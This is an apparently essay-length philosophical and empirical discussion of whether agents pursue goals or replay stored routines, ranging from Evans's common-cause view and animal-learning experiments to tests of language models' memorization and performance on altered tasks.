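The common-cause view comes from a debate about language. In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with only a hundred sentences. It has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*, and each sentence joins one predicate to one name. For example, *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy. One speaker could know the language as a list of a hundred sentences with their meanings. Another could know the meanings of the ten names and ten predicates and one rule for combining them, 21 items in all. Both would understand every sentence in the same way, so Dummett would presumably credit them with the same knowledge.

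Evans thought there was a real difference between them. When the second speaker hears any of the ten sentences containing *a*, the same inner state helps to produce her understanding, whereas the first speaker has a separate state for each sentence. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes the resulting position, on which speakers have dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and a good theory of meaning must fit the causal structure of the physical states that constitute those dispositions. Unlike Ryle's dispositions, these are states that cause things to happen.

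The two speakers understand the hundred sentences in the same way today, but the difference between them can still show up in behaviour. If the second speaker learns from a single sentence that *a* actually names John's brother, she can correct her understanding of the other nine, while the first speaker has to correct each one separately. An injury might also deprive the second speaker of all ten sentences at once. Evans proposed looking for evidence of which states people have in how they learn and lose parts of a language.

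For goals, the condition requires a state *g* that helps to produce the act in every situation *s*. With *g* in place, the act *T*(*g*, *s*) leads to the goal wherever the goal is within reach. Replacing *g* with *g*′ must turn all the acts towards another goal. The errand robot's goal entry and the map robot's destination both meet this condition. Nothing in the list robot meets it, because its seven journeys to the cup depend on seven separate rows.

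Beliefs can pass or fail the same test. The errand robot has a single state for what to fetch but none for where the cup is, so if someone moves the cup to the stove, seven rows are wrong. A builder could fix this by splitting the table into one that pairs each thing with its place and another that pairs each place and arrangement of the doors with commands. A single correction would then send the robot to the cup's new place in all seven situations, though the robot would still look up its route instead of searching for one. The split also saves memory, as grammar does for Evans's second speaker. With a hundred things kept in three places, a single table needs 100 × 8 = 800 rows, but the split version needs only 100 + 3 × 8 = 124.

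Martin Davies, a philosopher who developed Evans's idea, required the causal structure inside the speaker to mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. If ten derivations all use the statement that *a* names John, a common factor must help to explain the speaker's ten responses. Davies did not think this factor had to be an explicit representation, such as a word stored in a cell. He also allowed that such a description could be only approximately true of a system, as he thought it was of some neural networks. For desire, this means a common cause need not look like a goal entry, and a system might have such a cause only to some degree.

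David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson raise a related complaint in their textbook on the philosophy of mind, which McDermott quotes. They imagine a tree like Block's that covers someone's whole life, beginning with every combination of light, pressure and gravity that could affect her body at the first moment. They argue that it would not have a mind, because the state that governs its early responses plays "the wrong kind of role" in causing the state that governs its later ones.

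Bertha's hour of conversation suggests a possible problem with that role. If the real Bertha wants tea throughout, the same desire helps to explain why she mentions the kettle after five minutes and complains of thirst after twenty. The table moves from one position to the next, and each position fixes every reply it can give. No part of it stays the same while the rest changes. McDermott replies that every program passes from state to state, so the two differ only in detail. He is right that a succession of states is not in itself a defect. But the errand robot's goal entry and the doors can each change without the other, and Bertha's table has no part that works like that entry.

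A common cause alone can't be enough for desire, though. A thermostat's dial setting is a single state, and changing it redirects everything the thermostat does towards a different temperature. But a thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so its means hardly vary. The common-cause view therefore also has to require a broad range of means.

Evans refused to call his speakers' inner states beliefs. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may use that belief to protect a child, get rid of rats or murder a neighbour, depending on what else she wants and believes, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid the substance can only avoid it. A person who wants a cup might ask for one, save up for one or be pleased to see one in a shop window, but the errand robot's goal entry only selects rows.

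### Skilled people who don't deliberate

People do many things without stopping to think. A driver on her way home changes gear, brakes and turns at the usual corner while talking to a passenger, and she wants to get home the whole time. If acting on a desire required working out the means at the time, much of what skilled people do would not count as acting on a desire. People would also seem to act on their desires less often as they got better at satisfying them.

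Heyes and Dickinson's condition does not mention consciousness, so its defenders can say that the driver's brain works out each turn too quickly for her to notice. That may be true of some turns. But if her brain retrieves a stored turn when the corner comes into view, they have to say that she turns out of habit, and not because she believes that it will get her home. Drivers who mean to go to the shop sometimes turn towards home instead, because that is what they usually do at that corner, and this lends some support to the view that such turns are habits.

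Another reply is that people can work out the means beforehand. Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with his thoughts on waking one morning. He needs a haircut and won't have another chance for two weeks. He decides to go to a barber in Camden Town because the one down the road will want to talk about philosophy, and to walk because the tube will be crowded and the weather is good. Once he has set out, he needn't think about how to put one foot in front of the other. In *Human Minds*, Papineau argues that advanced reasoning gave people new ways of adjusting older systems of behavioural dispositions rather than replacing them.

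If that is right, the process view could allow stored routines as long as the agent can still reason when one of them fails. The driver would then qualify, because she would work out another way home if the road were closed, but the list robot would not, because it has no planner to use when its list fails. This amendment seems sensible, but it considerably weakens the original requirement. The driver now counts as acting on her desire partly because of what she *would* do if things were different, and she need not work out on the spot the means she actually uses.

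Some routine is unavoidable. Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that intelligent action can't always come from prior reasoning, because reasoning is itself something people do well or badly, so it would need prior reasoning too, and so on without end. The map robot works out its route by a fixed procedure of crossing off shut doors and comparing lengths, and nobody thinks it must also work out how to compare two numbers.

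The common-cause view accounts for skill more easily. The driver's desire to get home can select a familiar turn much as the goal entry selects a row. If she then remembers that she needs milk and every later turn changes to suit, the turns depend on what she wants. If she turns towards home anyway, that turn is a slip because it doesn't depend on what she now wants. The view can distinguish skilled action from a slip without requiring her to deliberate in either case.

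There may be no single account of all these cases. Butterfill argues that no single model fits every purposive action, so there must be at least two kinds. He notes that even mere responses may have nothing important in common.

### Planning without a single goal

The errand robot has a single goal state and does no planning. A robot could also plan without having a single goal state. Suppose McDermott's kind of compiler stops halfway through turning the map robot into a list, when all eight branches still compare routes and each has its own copy of the destination. The robot then has eight planners, and every time it sets out, one of them searches for the shortest route to the cup.

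If someone now changes the destination from the table to the stove in the branch for "A shut, B open, C open", the robot will fetch the kettle in that situation and the cup in the other six where a door is open. The robot works out its means on every run, but no single state directs all the runs. Whether a system computes its means online is therefore independent of whether its runs have a common cause.

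All four robots fetch the cup in the same seven situations. If we suppose that seven are enough for the breadth view, the verdicts are as follows:

| Robot | Breadth view | Process view | Common-cause view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map robot | wants the cup | wants the cup | wants the cup |
| List robot | wants the cup | does not | does not |
| Errand robot, set to "cup" | wants the cup | does not, unless retrieving a row counts as reasoning | wants the cup |
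| Robot with eight planners | wants the cup | wants the cup | does not |

The last row is awkward for the common-cause view. On any one run, the robot with eight planners has a destination, a map and a program that finds the way, so it seems odd to deny that it is trying to get the cup. A defender could say that it has eight desires that happen to be for the same cup, each explaining only the acts in its own branch. On that view, if a door slammed halfway through a run and a different branch took over, the robot would start acting on a different desire.

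The same thing could turn out to be true of people. A woman who wants her children to be safe locks up the medicines, drives slowly and campaigns for a crossing outside the school. Suppose brain scientists found that three unconnected states caused these acts, any of which could disappear without affecting the others. On the breadth view, she would still have the single desire her friends have always attributed to her. On the common-cause view, she would have three desires, and her friends would have been wrong to think that one concern explained all three acts.

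## How do experiments on animals and people tell learned routines from pursuit of a goal?

Psychologists have had to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it is running through learned routines or pursuing a goal, whereas someone who builds a robot can read its program to see whether it plans. They do have an advantage over a judge facing Block's machine, because a rat's repertoire of learned routines is fairly small and an experimenter who trained the rat knows much of it. She can put the rat in a situation that its training did not cover and see what it does. But old routines can carry over to new situations and combine there, and it is hard to know in advance how much they will let the rat do.

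### Habits or a map

Clark Hull, an American psychologist, thought that habits could explain purpose. *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (Hull, 1934) defines a habit family as two or more sequences of acts that start from the same stimulus and end in the same reaction. For example, someone who meets a pool of water on a footpath can go round it on the left or the right, and both ways lead back to the path. The family is a hierarchy if some of its habits are stronger than others, as when rats that know a long and a short path to food come to prefer the short one.

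So far, Hull's rat resembles the robot that has directions through each door and takes the first open one. But animals also take short routes in places where they have only used long ones. To explain this, Hull supposed that young rats running about in open space acquire "a vast repertoire" of ways to get from one point to another, and that what a rat learns on one route transfers to the other routes in the same family.

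He suggested a mechanism for the transfer. Part of an animal's reaction to food, such as salivating, can begin before it reaches the food. With practice, this reaction begins at the start of the route and acts as a further stimulus. Earlier in the rat's life, this stimulus has become linked to the first step of the long route, with a strength of, say, 4, and to the first step of the short route, with a strength of 8. Now the rat finds food in a new maze by the long route. After a few runs, the sight of the starting point sets off the anticipatory reaction, which favours the short route. Practice in the new maze raises the strength of the long route to only about 5, so the rat takes a short cut that it has never used there.

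Hull's numbers are invented, but they lead to predictions that don't follow from simply asking what the rat wants. In one maze, a closed door blocked the short route to the food. Rats had to go past it into a dead end first, and the door was open when they came back. Hull supposed that repeated failure at the door would weaken the tendency to take the short route from 8 to 4, while practice would strengthen the tendency to take the long one to 7. The rat would then keep going the long way even if it found the door open. A sudden buzzer should disturb both tendencies, lowering the long-route tendency to 5 and restoring the short-route tendency to 6, so the rat should take the short route.

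Hull regarded the anticipatory reaction as the physical basis of the idea of a goal, so his theory has more room for purpose than it appears to. His rat has only habits, but a single inner state helps select among all its routes to food, much as the goal entry does in the errand robot.

Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats learn where things are and store this as something like a map. Some of the early evidence came from D. A. Macfarlane, who reported in 1930 that rats that had learned a maze by swimming still took the correct turns when they had to run through it, and vice versa. Swimming and running use the muscles differently, so the rats must have learned more than a chain of muscle movements. They might still have learned a list of turns rather than a map, though, since a rat can follow "left at the first corner" by swimming or running.

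In another experiment from 1930, Tolman and C. H. Honzik gave rats three paths to food. When a block closed the shortest path near its start, the rats took the second. The second path rejoined the first further on, so a block beyond that junction closed both, and the rats then went directly to the third. A fixed order of preference would have sent them down the second path and into the block again. But the rats had already used all three paths, so the experiment did not test whether they could find a new one.

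Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For seven days they ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, twice a day to each side. Then they made half the rats hungry and half thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats mostly went left and the thirsty ones mostly went right. Food and water had not rewarded either turn during training, so the rats could not have been relying on a record of which turn had been rewarded. They must have learned something about what was at each end.

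In Tolman's most famous test, the sunburst maze of 1946, he and his colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. Of the 53 rats that chose one, 19 took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. The results included only 12 of the paths, so if the rats had chosen at random, about four or five would have taken each.

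The result has not held up well. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found that animals or people took the short cut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent, they preferred paths next to the one they had learned. Tolman's team had also put a lamp behind the food, the only light in the room, so an animal could have passed the original test with a single routine, going towards the light. In two later studies, people who seemed to take the short cut were guided mainly by a visual cue.

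### Pigeons, a box and a banana

In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described an experiment in which he hung a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees and left a wooden crate nearby. All six jumped for the banana and failed to reach it. One of them then paced about for several minutes before suddenly pushing the crate most of the way to the banana, jumping up from it and tearing the banana down. Köhler thought the chimpanzee had shown insight, because it found the solution suddenly and carried it out smoothly. But nobody knew what the chimpanzees had previously learned about boxes.

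In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) repeated the problem with birds whose training they controlled. They taught pigeons to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which they kept moving around the edge of the chamber. Separately, they fixed the box under a toy banana and taught the birds to climb onto the box and peck the banana. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box when the banana was there.

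Then they hung the banana out of reach, moved the box and removed the green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Rather suddenly, each began to push the box towards the banana, correcting course as it went, then stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked the banana. All three took less than two minutes. A fourth, apparently put off by bright lights for filming, took 24 minutes.

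Epstein and colleagues varied the training and found out which routines mattered. Two birds could climb and peck but had never learned to push, and they did not move the box. Another two had learned to push but not to aim their pushes, and they pushed the box all over the floor. One of them happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes, then climbed up and pecked.

The researchers tentatively suggested that the bird looked back and forth because two sets of habits were competing. On their account, it then pushed the box because jumping at the banana was no longer rewarded. Once the box was under the banana, the bird faced the scene in which it had learned to climb, and that set off the last routine. It is less clear why the birds pushed towards the banana at all. Earlier rewards for pecking it seem to have mattered, since birds that had only learned to push the box towards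 the spot began pushing it towards the banana only after the researchers taught them to peck the banana. Epstein (1985) later reported in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* that a pigeon taught to climb, push and peck as three separate acts still put them together.

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, repeated the original result with two new birds, then tested whether the birds knew which boxes were useless, as they would if they understood what the box was for. In the repeat, one bird failed at first, pushing the box around for 20 minutes, often near the banana, without climbing on it. It had learned to keep pushing until food appeared. After training that rewarded it only for stopping at the target, it solved the problem in 128 seconds. The other bird took 166 seconds.

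Cook and Fowler then gave pigeons two boxes. The birds had received the same rewards for pushing each, but they could stand on only one. They pushed both extensively, with no preference for the useful one. This is better evidence about what the birds understood than the original solution, because a learned routine and pursuit of a goal predict different behaviour here. But a pigeon that had also learned to push only boxes it had previously stood on could pass this test without working out why its choice was right.

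Epstein and colleagues suggested that their account might also apply to chimpanzees and children, who have probably pushed and climbed on things before they solve such problems. They may be right, but a chimpanzee that had learned the same acts might still combine them by foreseeing the result. The pigeons' success shows only that a sudden, smooth and new solution doesn't prove foresight.

### Spoiling the reward

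The standard modern test changes only what the animal wants. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Later, away from the lever, they followed one of the foods with an injection that caused nausea. Then they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food.

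Withholding the food is essential because, if pressing still produced the spoiled food, a rat could learn afresh that pressing was unpleasant, and any habit would fade. Without food, the rat has only its existing knowledge that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. They often use two levers, each with a different food. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, explain that the second lever controls for general effects on motivation. A queasy rat might press both levers less, but only a rat that connects each lever with its food will avoid the lever for the spoiled food and keep pressing the other.

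A rat can pass this test early in training and fail it later. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned a food 100 times pressed less for it once it was spoiled, but rats that had earned it 500 times did not. Researchers usually interpret this to mean that rats first press to get the food and later press out of habit. A rat that keeps pressing after earning the food 500 times may still dislike the food when it gets it.

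Outcome devaluation rules out a routine whose strength depends only on the reward it has earned in the past, but it doesn't rule out every kind of table. A machine could store which food each lever brings and whether each food is currently good or bad. With two foods there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, so the machine could pass the test by looking up which lever to press in a table with four rows. A rat's history is evidence against such a table, because nobody taught the rat what to do at the levers when one food had gone bad. If the rat had experienced many such changes with the levers in front of it, passing would be much weaker evidence against a table.

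In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) describe how hard it has been to produce in people the habits that long training produces in animals. The degraded contingency test reverses the effect of responding so that it prevents the reward, as pecking did for Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon. This test did not detect the expected habits either.

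When people keep responding for a reward that researchers tried to make less appealing, the attempt may have failed. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that poor devaluation can make actions aimed at a goal look like habits. For example, someone who still slightly wants chocolate has a reason to keep pressing a button for it.

In a third test, called response remapping, people learn which key to press for each signal, and then the correct keys change. Pressing the old key counts as a sign of habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared this test with outcome devaluation and got different results. No one took both tests. There were also only two keys, so every wrong press in the remapping test was a press of the old key. With four keys, a random mistake would hit the old key only one time in three.

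### A choice in two steps

Outcome devaluation usually gives researchers one change of value to study per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task in which values change slightly on every trial. A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to screen *a* 70 per cent of the time and to screen *b* otherwise, while choosing B reverses these odds. On either screen, the player then chooses between two options, each of which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

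Suppose a player chooses A, has the unusual luck of reaching screen *b*, and wins money there. A learner that simply repeats whatever has paid off becomes more likely to choose A. A planner works out where each choice leads. If V(*a*) and V(*b*) are what it expects to win on the two screens, then

value of A = 0.7 × V(*a*) + 0.3 × V(*b*)

value of B = 0.3 × V(*a*) + 0.7 × V(*b*).

If both screens were worth 0.5 before the win and *b* is now worth 0.75, the planner values A at 0.575 and B at 0.675, so it switches to B even though the win followed A. Researchers call the first learner model-free and the planner model-based, because only the planner uses a model of what its actions lead to.

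Daw and colleagues had 17 people play about 200 rounds each. On average, their choices showed signs of both model-free learning and planning. People tended to repeat a choice that had paid off, but the effect of a win also depended on whether they had reached the screen in the usual way. In the best-fitting mixture, the median weight was 61 per cent for the model-free learner and 39 per cent for the planner. Brain scans complicated the idea of two separate systems, because activity in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had associated with model-free learning alone, reflected both kinds of prediction in proportions that matched each person's choices.

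The task is still in use. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports that participants had an average planning weight of 0.63, with no significant link between that weight and how severe their alcohol use disorder was.

One weakness of the task is that planning brings almost no extra reward over model-free learning. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found no advantage for planning in simulations of this task. People may plan anyway because the experimenter has explained the rules, but an animal has little reason to.

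### Four rows that pass for a plan

Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which planning has a larger advantage. Each choice leads to its usual screen 80 per cent of the time, and the second screen offers no further choice. One of the two possible second screens gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. A planner now wins on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

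As a side effect, the change made the model-free learner look like a planner. When the learner strongly prefers one choice, that choice is usually the right one. Right choices lead more often than wrong ones to a win on the usual screen or a loss on the unusual one. The learner tends to repeat its choice after these events because it already strongly preferred that choice, and researchers take this pattern as a sign of planning. The problem disappeared in the simpler version when the statistical analysis also took into account whether the previous choice had been right.

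No such correction helps with another impostor. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that treats the result of the last trial as a signal for the next, as a driver treats a traffic light. It learns a fixed response to each of four signals:

| What happened on the last trial | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| won on screen *a* | choose A |
| won on screen *b* | choose B |
| lost on screen *a* | choose B |
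| lost on screen *b* | choose A |

This is a lookup table half as long as the list robot's. If the agent chooses A, lands on *b* by luck and wins, it switches to B, as the planner does. It does this without predicting where B will lead, because it has learned only that choosing B tends to win after a win on *b*.

The table works because the better screen pays 80 per cent of the time and the worse one fails to pay 80 per cent of the time. Whichever screen the agent was on, the last result therefore points to the right choice on about 80 per cent of trials. The right choice wins with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the wrong one with a probability of 0.32. The table's rate of winning is then about

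0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608,

or slightly less because the screens sometimes swap. That beats the ordinary model-free learner, so an animal would have some reason to pick up the trick.

A researcher can tell this agent from a planner by looking at earlier trials, since only the last trial affects the agent's choice, while a planner's expectations build up over many. But that check doesn't distinguish a planner from another agent, which keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently better and chooses A or B accordingly. If this agent starts undecided and wins twice on *a*, its estimate of the probability that *a* is better rises to 80 per cent and then to about 94 per cent (ignoring the small chance of a swap). One loss on *a* brings the estimate back to 80 per cent, so the agent still chooses A, whereas the four-row table would switch at once. In the simulations, this agent won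 about as often as the planner and made very similar choices.

Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had simulated ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, whereas a person typically plays about 200 trials. They thought most people in earlier studies were unlikely to have used such shortcuts, because those people had played only briefly and knew the rules. Long practice might change this. After a lot of extra training, people can keep up what looks like planning while doing a demanding second task, as we would expect if they had turned their plans into a few stored responses. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) used 500 trials, so its participants had more time to find shortcuts, although they too knew how the task worked.

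One remedy is to change where the choices lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version in which A sometimes stops leading mainly to *a* and starts leading mainly to *b*. Winning on *a* then no longer means that A is the better choice, so the four rows fail. But four other rows would do, if the agent could estimate both which screen was better and which choice currently led there:

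| Better screen | A usually leads to | Choose |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | A |
| *a* | *b* | B |
| *b* | *a* | B |
| *b* | *b* | A |

This agent looks up its choice, but one of its inputs is an estimate of what A will do, which is close to what Heyes and Dickinson meant by an instrumental belief. It is now hard to say what a planner has that this agent lacks, at least in a task with only two choices. The difference would be easier to find in a larger task, because the agent's table would need many more rows while the planner could keep using the same method.

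Researchers can also mistake a plan for a habit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) examines whether people choose whole sequences of actions. Someone might choose "A, then the left-hand option" as a single unit and carry it out whichever screen appears. If the sequence is rewarded, they repeat it, which looks model-free even if they chose it by thinking about its results. A plan can include routines, such as the gear changes in a drive home.

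### Improvising from stock

Skilled improvisers also seem to work with such units. In 2014 the music researcher Martin Norgaard used a computer to search 48 solos by the jazz saxophonist Charlie Parker for repeated patterns. He recorded each melody as steps up and down, so a phrase counted as the same in any key. About 83 per cent of the notes began a four-step (five-note) pattern that occurred elsewhere in the solos, and about 58 per cent still did when the rhythm also had to match. The longest repeated pattern had 49 steps.

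Norgaard was testing whether a player inserts stored phrases as he goes along or makes up the notes by following the rules of jazz harmony, repeating patterns only by accident. Short patterns could repeat under either theory. If Parker never moved more than four half-steps at a time, there would be only 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 possible patterns of four moves, and a player following scales and chords would mostly use a small part of those. Long patterns, and patterns that also match in rhythm, are much harder to explain as accidents, and Norgaard concluded that Parker did insert stored phrases.

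Parker could still have been pursuing a goal when he played stored phrases. A player who wants to reach a certain chord in two bars can pick a stored phrase that ends there, as the errand robot picks a row that ends at the kettle. Counting repetitions shows that the phrases were stored, but not how he chose them. To find that out, a researcher would have had to change something during the solo, such as by having the pianist play an unexpected chord, and see whether Parker's next phrase changed to fit.

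Oral poetry provides a clearer view of how stock phrases fit together. In the late 1920s the classicist Milman Parry noticed that Homer's descriptions of his heroes depend largely on how much of the line is left to fill:

| Space left in the line | Achilles | Odysseus |
|---|---|---|
| short | divine Achilles | divine Odysseus |
| medium | swift-footed Achilles | resourceful Odysseus |
| long | swift-footed divine Achilles | much-enduring divine Odysseus |

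Parry called such phrases formulas and argued that they came from a tradition of poets who composed as they sang. A poet who needs to name a hero has no time to invent a phrase with the right rhythm, so he uses one that generations of singers have worked out. The poet's table has the same form as the errand robot's, but the hero replaces the goal and the space left in the line replaces the doors. If the story turns from Achilles to Odysseus, the phrase for every space changes, or at least the name in it does.

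Parry went to Yugoslavia in the 1930s to see such poets at work, and recorded singers of epic songs with Albert Lord as his assistant. In 1935 he had one of the best singers, Avdo Međedović, listen to another man perform a 2,294-line song that Avdo had never heard. Parry then asked Avdo to sing it, and Avdo's version ran to 6,313 lines. He kept the story but added descriptions and speeches of his own.

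Avdo can't have stored that performance, because he had only just heard the story, but he had stored much of what went into it. Lord found that singers have ready-made phrases and also ready-made scenes, such as a council meeting or a hero arming for battle, which they can lengthen or shorten to suit the occasion. Asking for a new song is therefore a test of whether a singer has memorized whole songs, not of whether he composes without routines. Avdo plainly used routines, but he still had to choose scenes that would get the hero to the end of the story.

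## When language models face altered or new problems, do stored routines explain what they do?

Parry knew that Avdo had never heard the song he was asked to sing. Researchers have a harder time knowing what is new to a language model, because its training text runs to trillions of words and nobody has read it all. Even a puzzle a researcher has just thought up may already be in that text, along with its solution. Researchers therefore take problems that models solve easily, change them slightly and check whether the answers change correctly. They also write new problems and keep them secret.

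A language model is a program with billions of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to make the program better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Further training rewards it for good answers. Critics often say the finished model only retrieves what it has learned, but they can mean very different things by this.

### What might a model retrieve?

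In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. Without him there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. He takes the goat over and comes back alone, takes the wolf over and brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over and comes back alone, then takes the goat over again.

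A model might have stored this answer word for word, which is verbatim recall. Or it might have stored the answer as a template, with gaps it could fill in to deal with a fox, a hen and a bag of corn as well. McDermott's storage slot for the name Pradeep works in much the same way.

Suppose someone asks what the farmer will pay if each crossing costs two coins. A model could get the seven crossings from one routine and multiply by two with another, even if nobody had asked about the fare before. It would be recombining routines, as the pigeons did when they pushed the box under the banana and climbed onto it.

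A model could also have learned to search. The farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage can each be on either bank, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements, and in six of them something gets eaten. The model could search the other ten for a series of crossings that leads from the starting arrangement to the finish. It would then be doing what the map robot does, except that it learned the method in training, while a programmer gave the robot its method.

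| What the model has stored | What it can handle | What should defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| the whole answer | the same puzzle again | any change that calls for a different answer |
| a template | a fox, a hen and some corn | a change in who eats what |
| routines it can combine | the cost of the crossings | a step that none of its routines covers |
| a method of search | new rules about who eats what | a puzzle too big to search in the time available |

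If the wolf also eats cabbage, the puzzle has no solution, because whichever item the farmer takes first, one of the two left behind will eat the other. A stored answer or template would still produce seven crossings, while a search would find no safe first move.

### How much can a model store?

Block's table needed a row for every conversation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random token sequences to measure how much a model can hold. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorized them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. If someone who has the model needs only 104 more bits to write out one of these sequences exactly, the model must be storing the other 600.

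Morris and colleagues gave the models more and more sequences until the total amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences.

At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. That is enough for a lot of text, but only a small table of replies. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹² possible prompts of three words, so the model would have 3.6 bits for each. There are 10¹⁶ prompts of four words, or about 2,800 for every bit, and 10⁸⁰ prompts of twenty words. By Shieber's formula, a store of this size could cover about two and a half seconds of conversation.

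The figure for a trillion parameters is an extrapolation, since the largest models in these capacity measurements had about 20 million. Estimates also vary with the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of small models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. Computers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and even if a model could use all 16 to store replies, there would still be more than 600 four-word prompts for every bit.

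Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, so it is better to compare a model's capacity with the text it was trained on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 520 tokens. It may have memorized some famous or often repeated passages, but it can't have memorized more than a small fraction of the text.

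Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, after removing duplicates. The models memorized the text when it was small enough to fit. When there was too much, they memorized less of it and got better at predicting new text. The researchers mention a theory that a full model has to save space by using the same information for many texts, much as Evans's second speaker does with grammar.

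Reciting a passage doesn't prove that a model memorized it. Morris and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could continue it exactly. With a large enough training set, the models succeeded about as often on passages they had never seen as on passages they had trained on. Some passages are predictable enough that a model can continue them without having seen them. A model can also correctly answer a sum that appears nowhere in its training text.

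A model therefore can't be a table of whole answers, but this is little evidence against stored templates, routines or methods, which take up far less room. The rule for carrying a digit, for example, fits in a few lines and works for every sum.

### Does rarity predict failure?

In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham proposed a looser version of the table idea for large language models (LLMs). He argues that a model can do a task if it was trained on similar enough ones, and will fail otherwise. He thinks this is because models have seen far more data than people have but are worse at generalizing from it.

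Cunningham classifies tasks by difficulty and by how rarely people face them. He expects rarity, relative to difficulty, to matter more for models than for people. His example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. A good chess player will probably play chmess only a little worse than chess, but Cunningham expects a typical model to play it much worse, because so much of the model's skill comes from imitation.

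He allows that a model can do rare tasks that break down into common ones. Hardly anyone has asked a model to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia, but questions about multiplication and capital cities are both common, so it can do both. Recombining routines in this way makes the theory much more plausible than a literal lookup table.

The theory would also explain why models tend to fail at tasks that take people a long time. A long task has more parts, so it is more likely to include a rare one. If one part in a hundred is too rare for the model, a task with ten parts has about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and a task with a hundred parts has about a 63 per cent chance. But a model that occasionally slips at common steps would show the same decline, so this is only weak evidence for the theory. Cunningham also points out that models that do better on one benchmark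 usually do better on others, which he attributes to the big AI companies using similar training data. That would also happen if some models were just better at reasoning.

Changing a task without making it harder is a better test. If a model relies mostly on having seen similar tasks, it should perform much worse after a small unfamiliar change.

### Odd sums, renamed blocks and blocked streets

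In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks under altered rules. The models usually did noticeably worse than under the ordinary rules, though still better than if they had been guessing. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in ordinary notation but made many mistakes in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62, while the usual routine gives 61. The researchers also swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game and altered a programming language so that it counted from one instead of zero. They concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer.

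Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on planning problems. They tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, the standard planning exercise of rearranging stacks of blocks, and it solved about a third of the ordinary problems. When they renamed the actions in the same problems, so that picking up a block became "attack", for example, GPT-4 solved almost none. The new names would not have affected a conventional planner, because it uses only the rules for what each action requires and changes, and those rules stayed the same.

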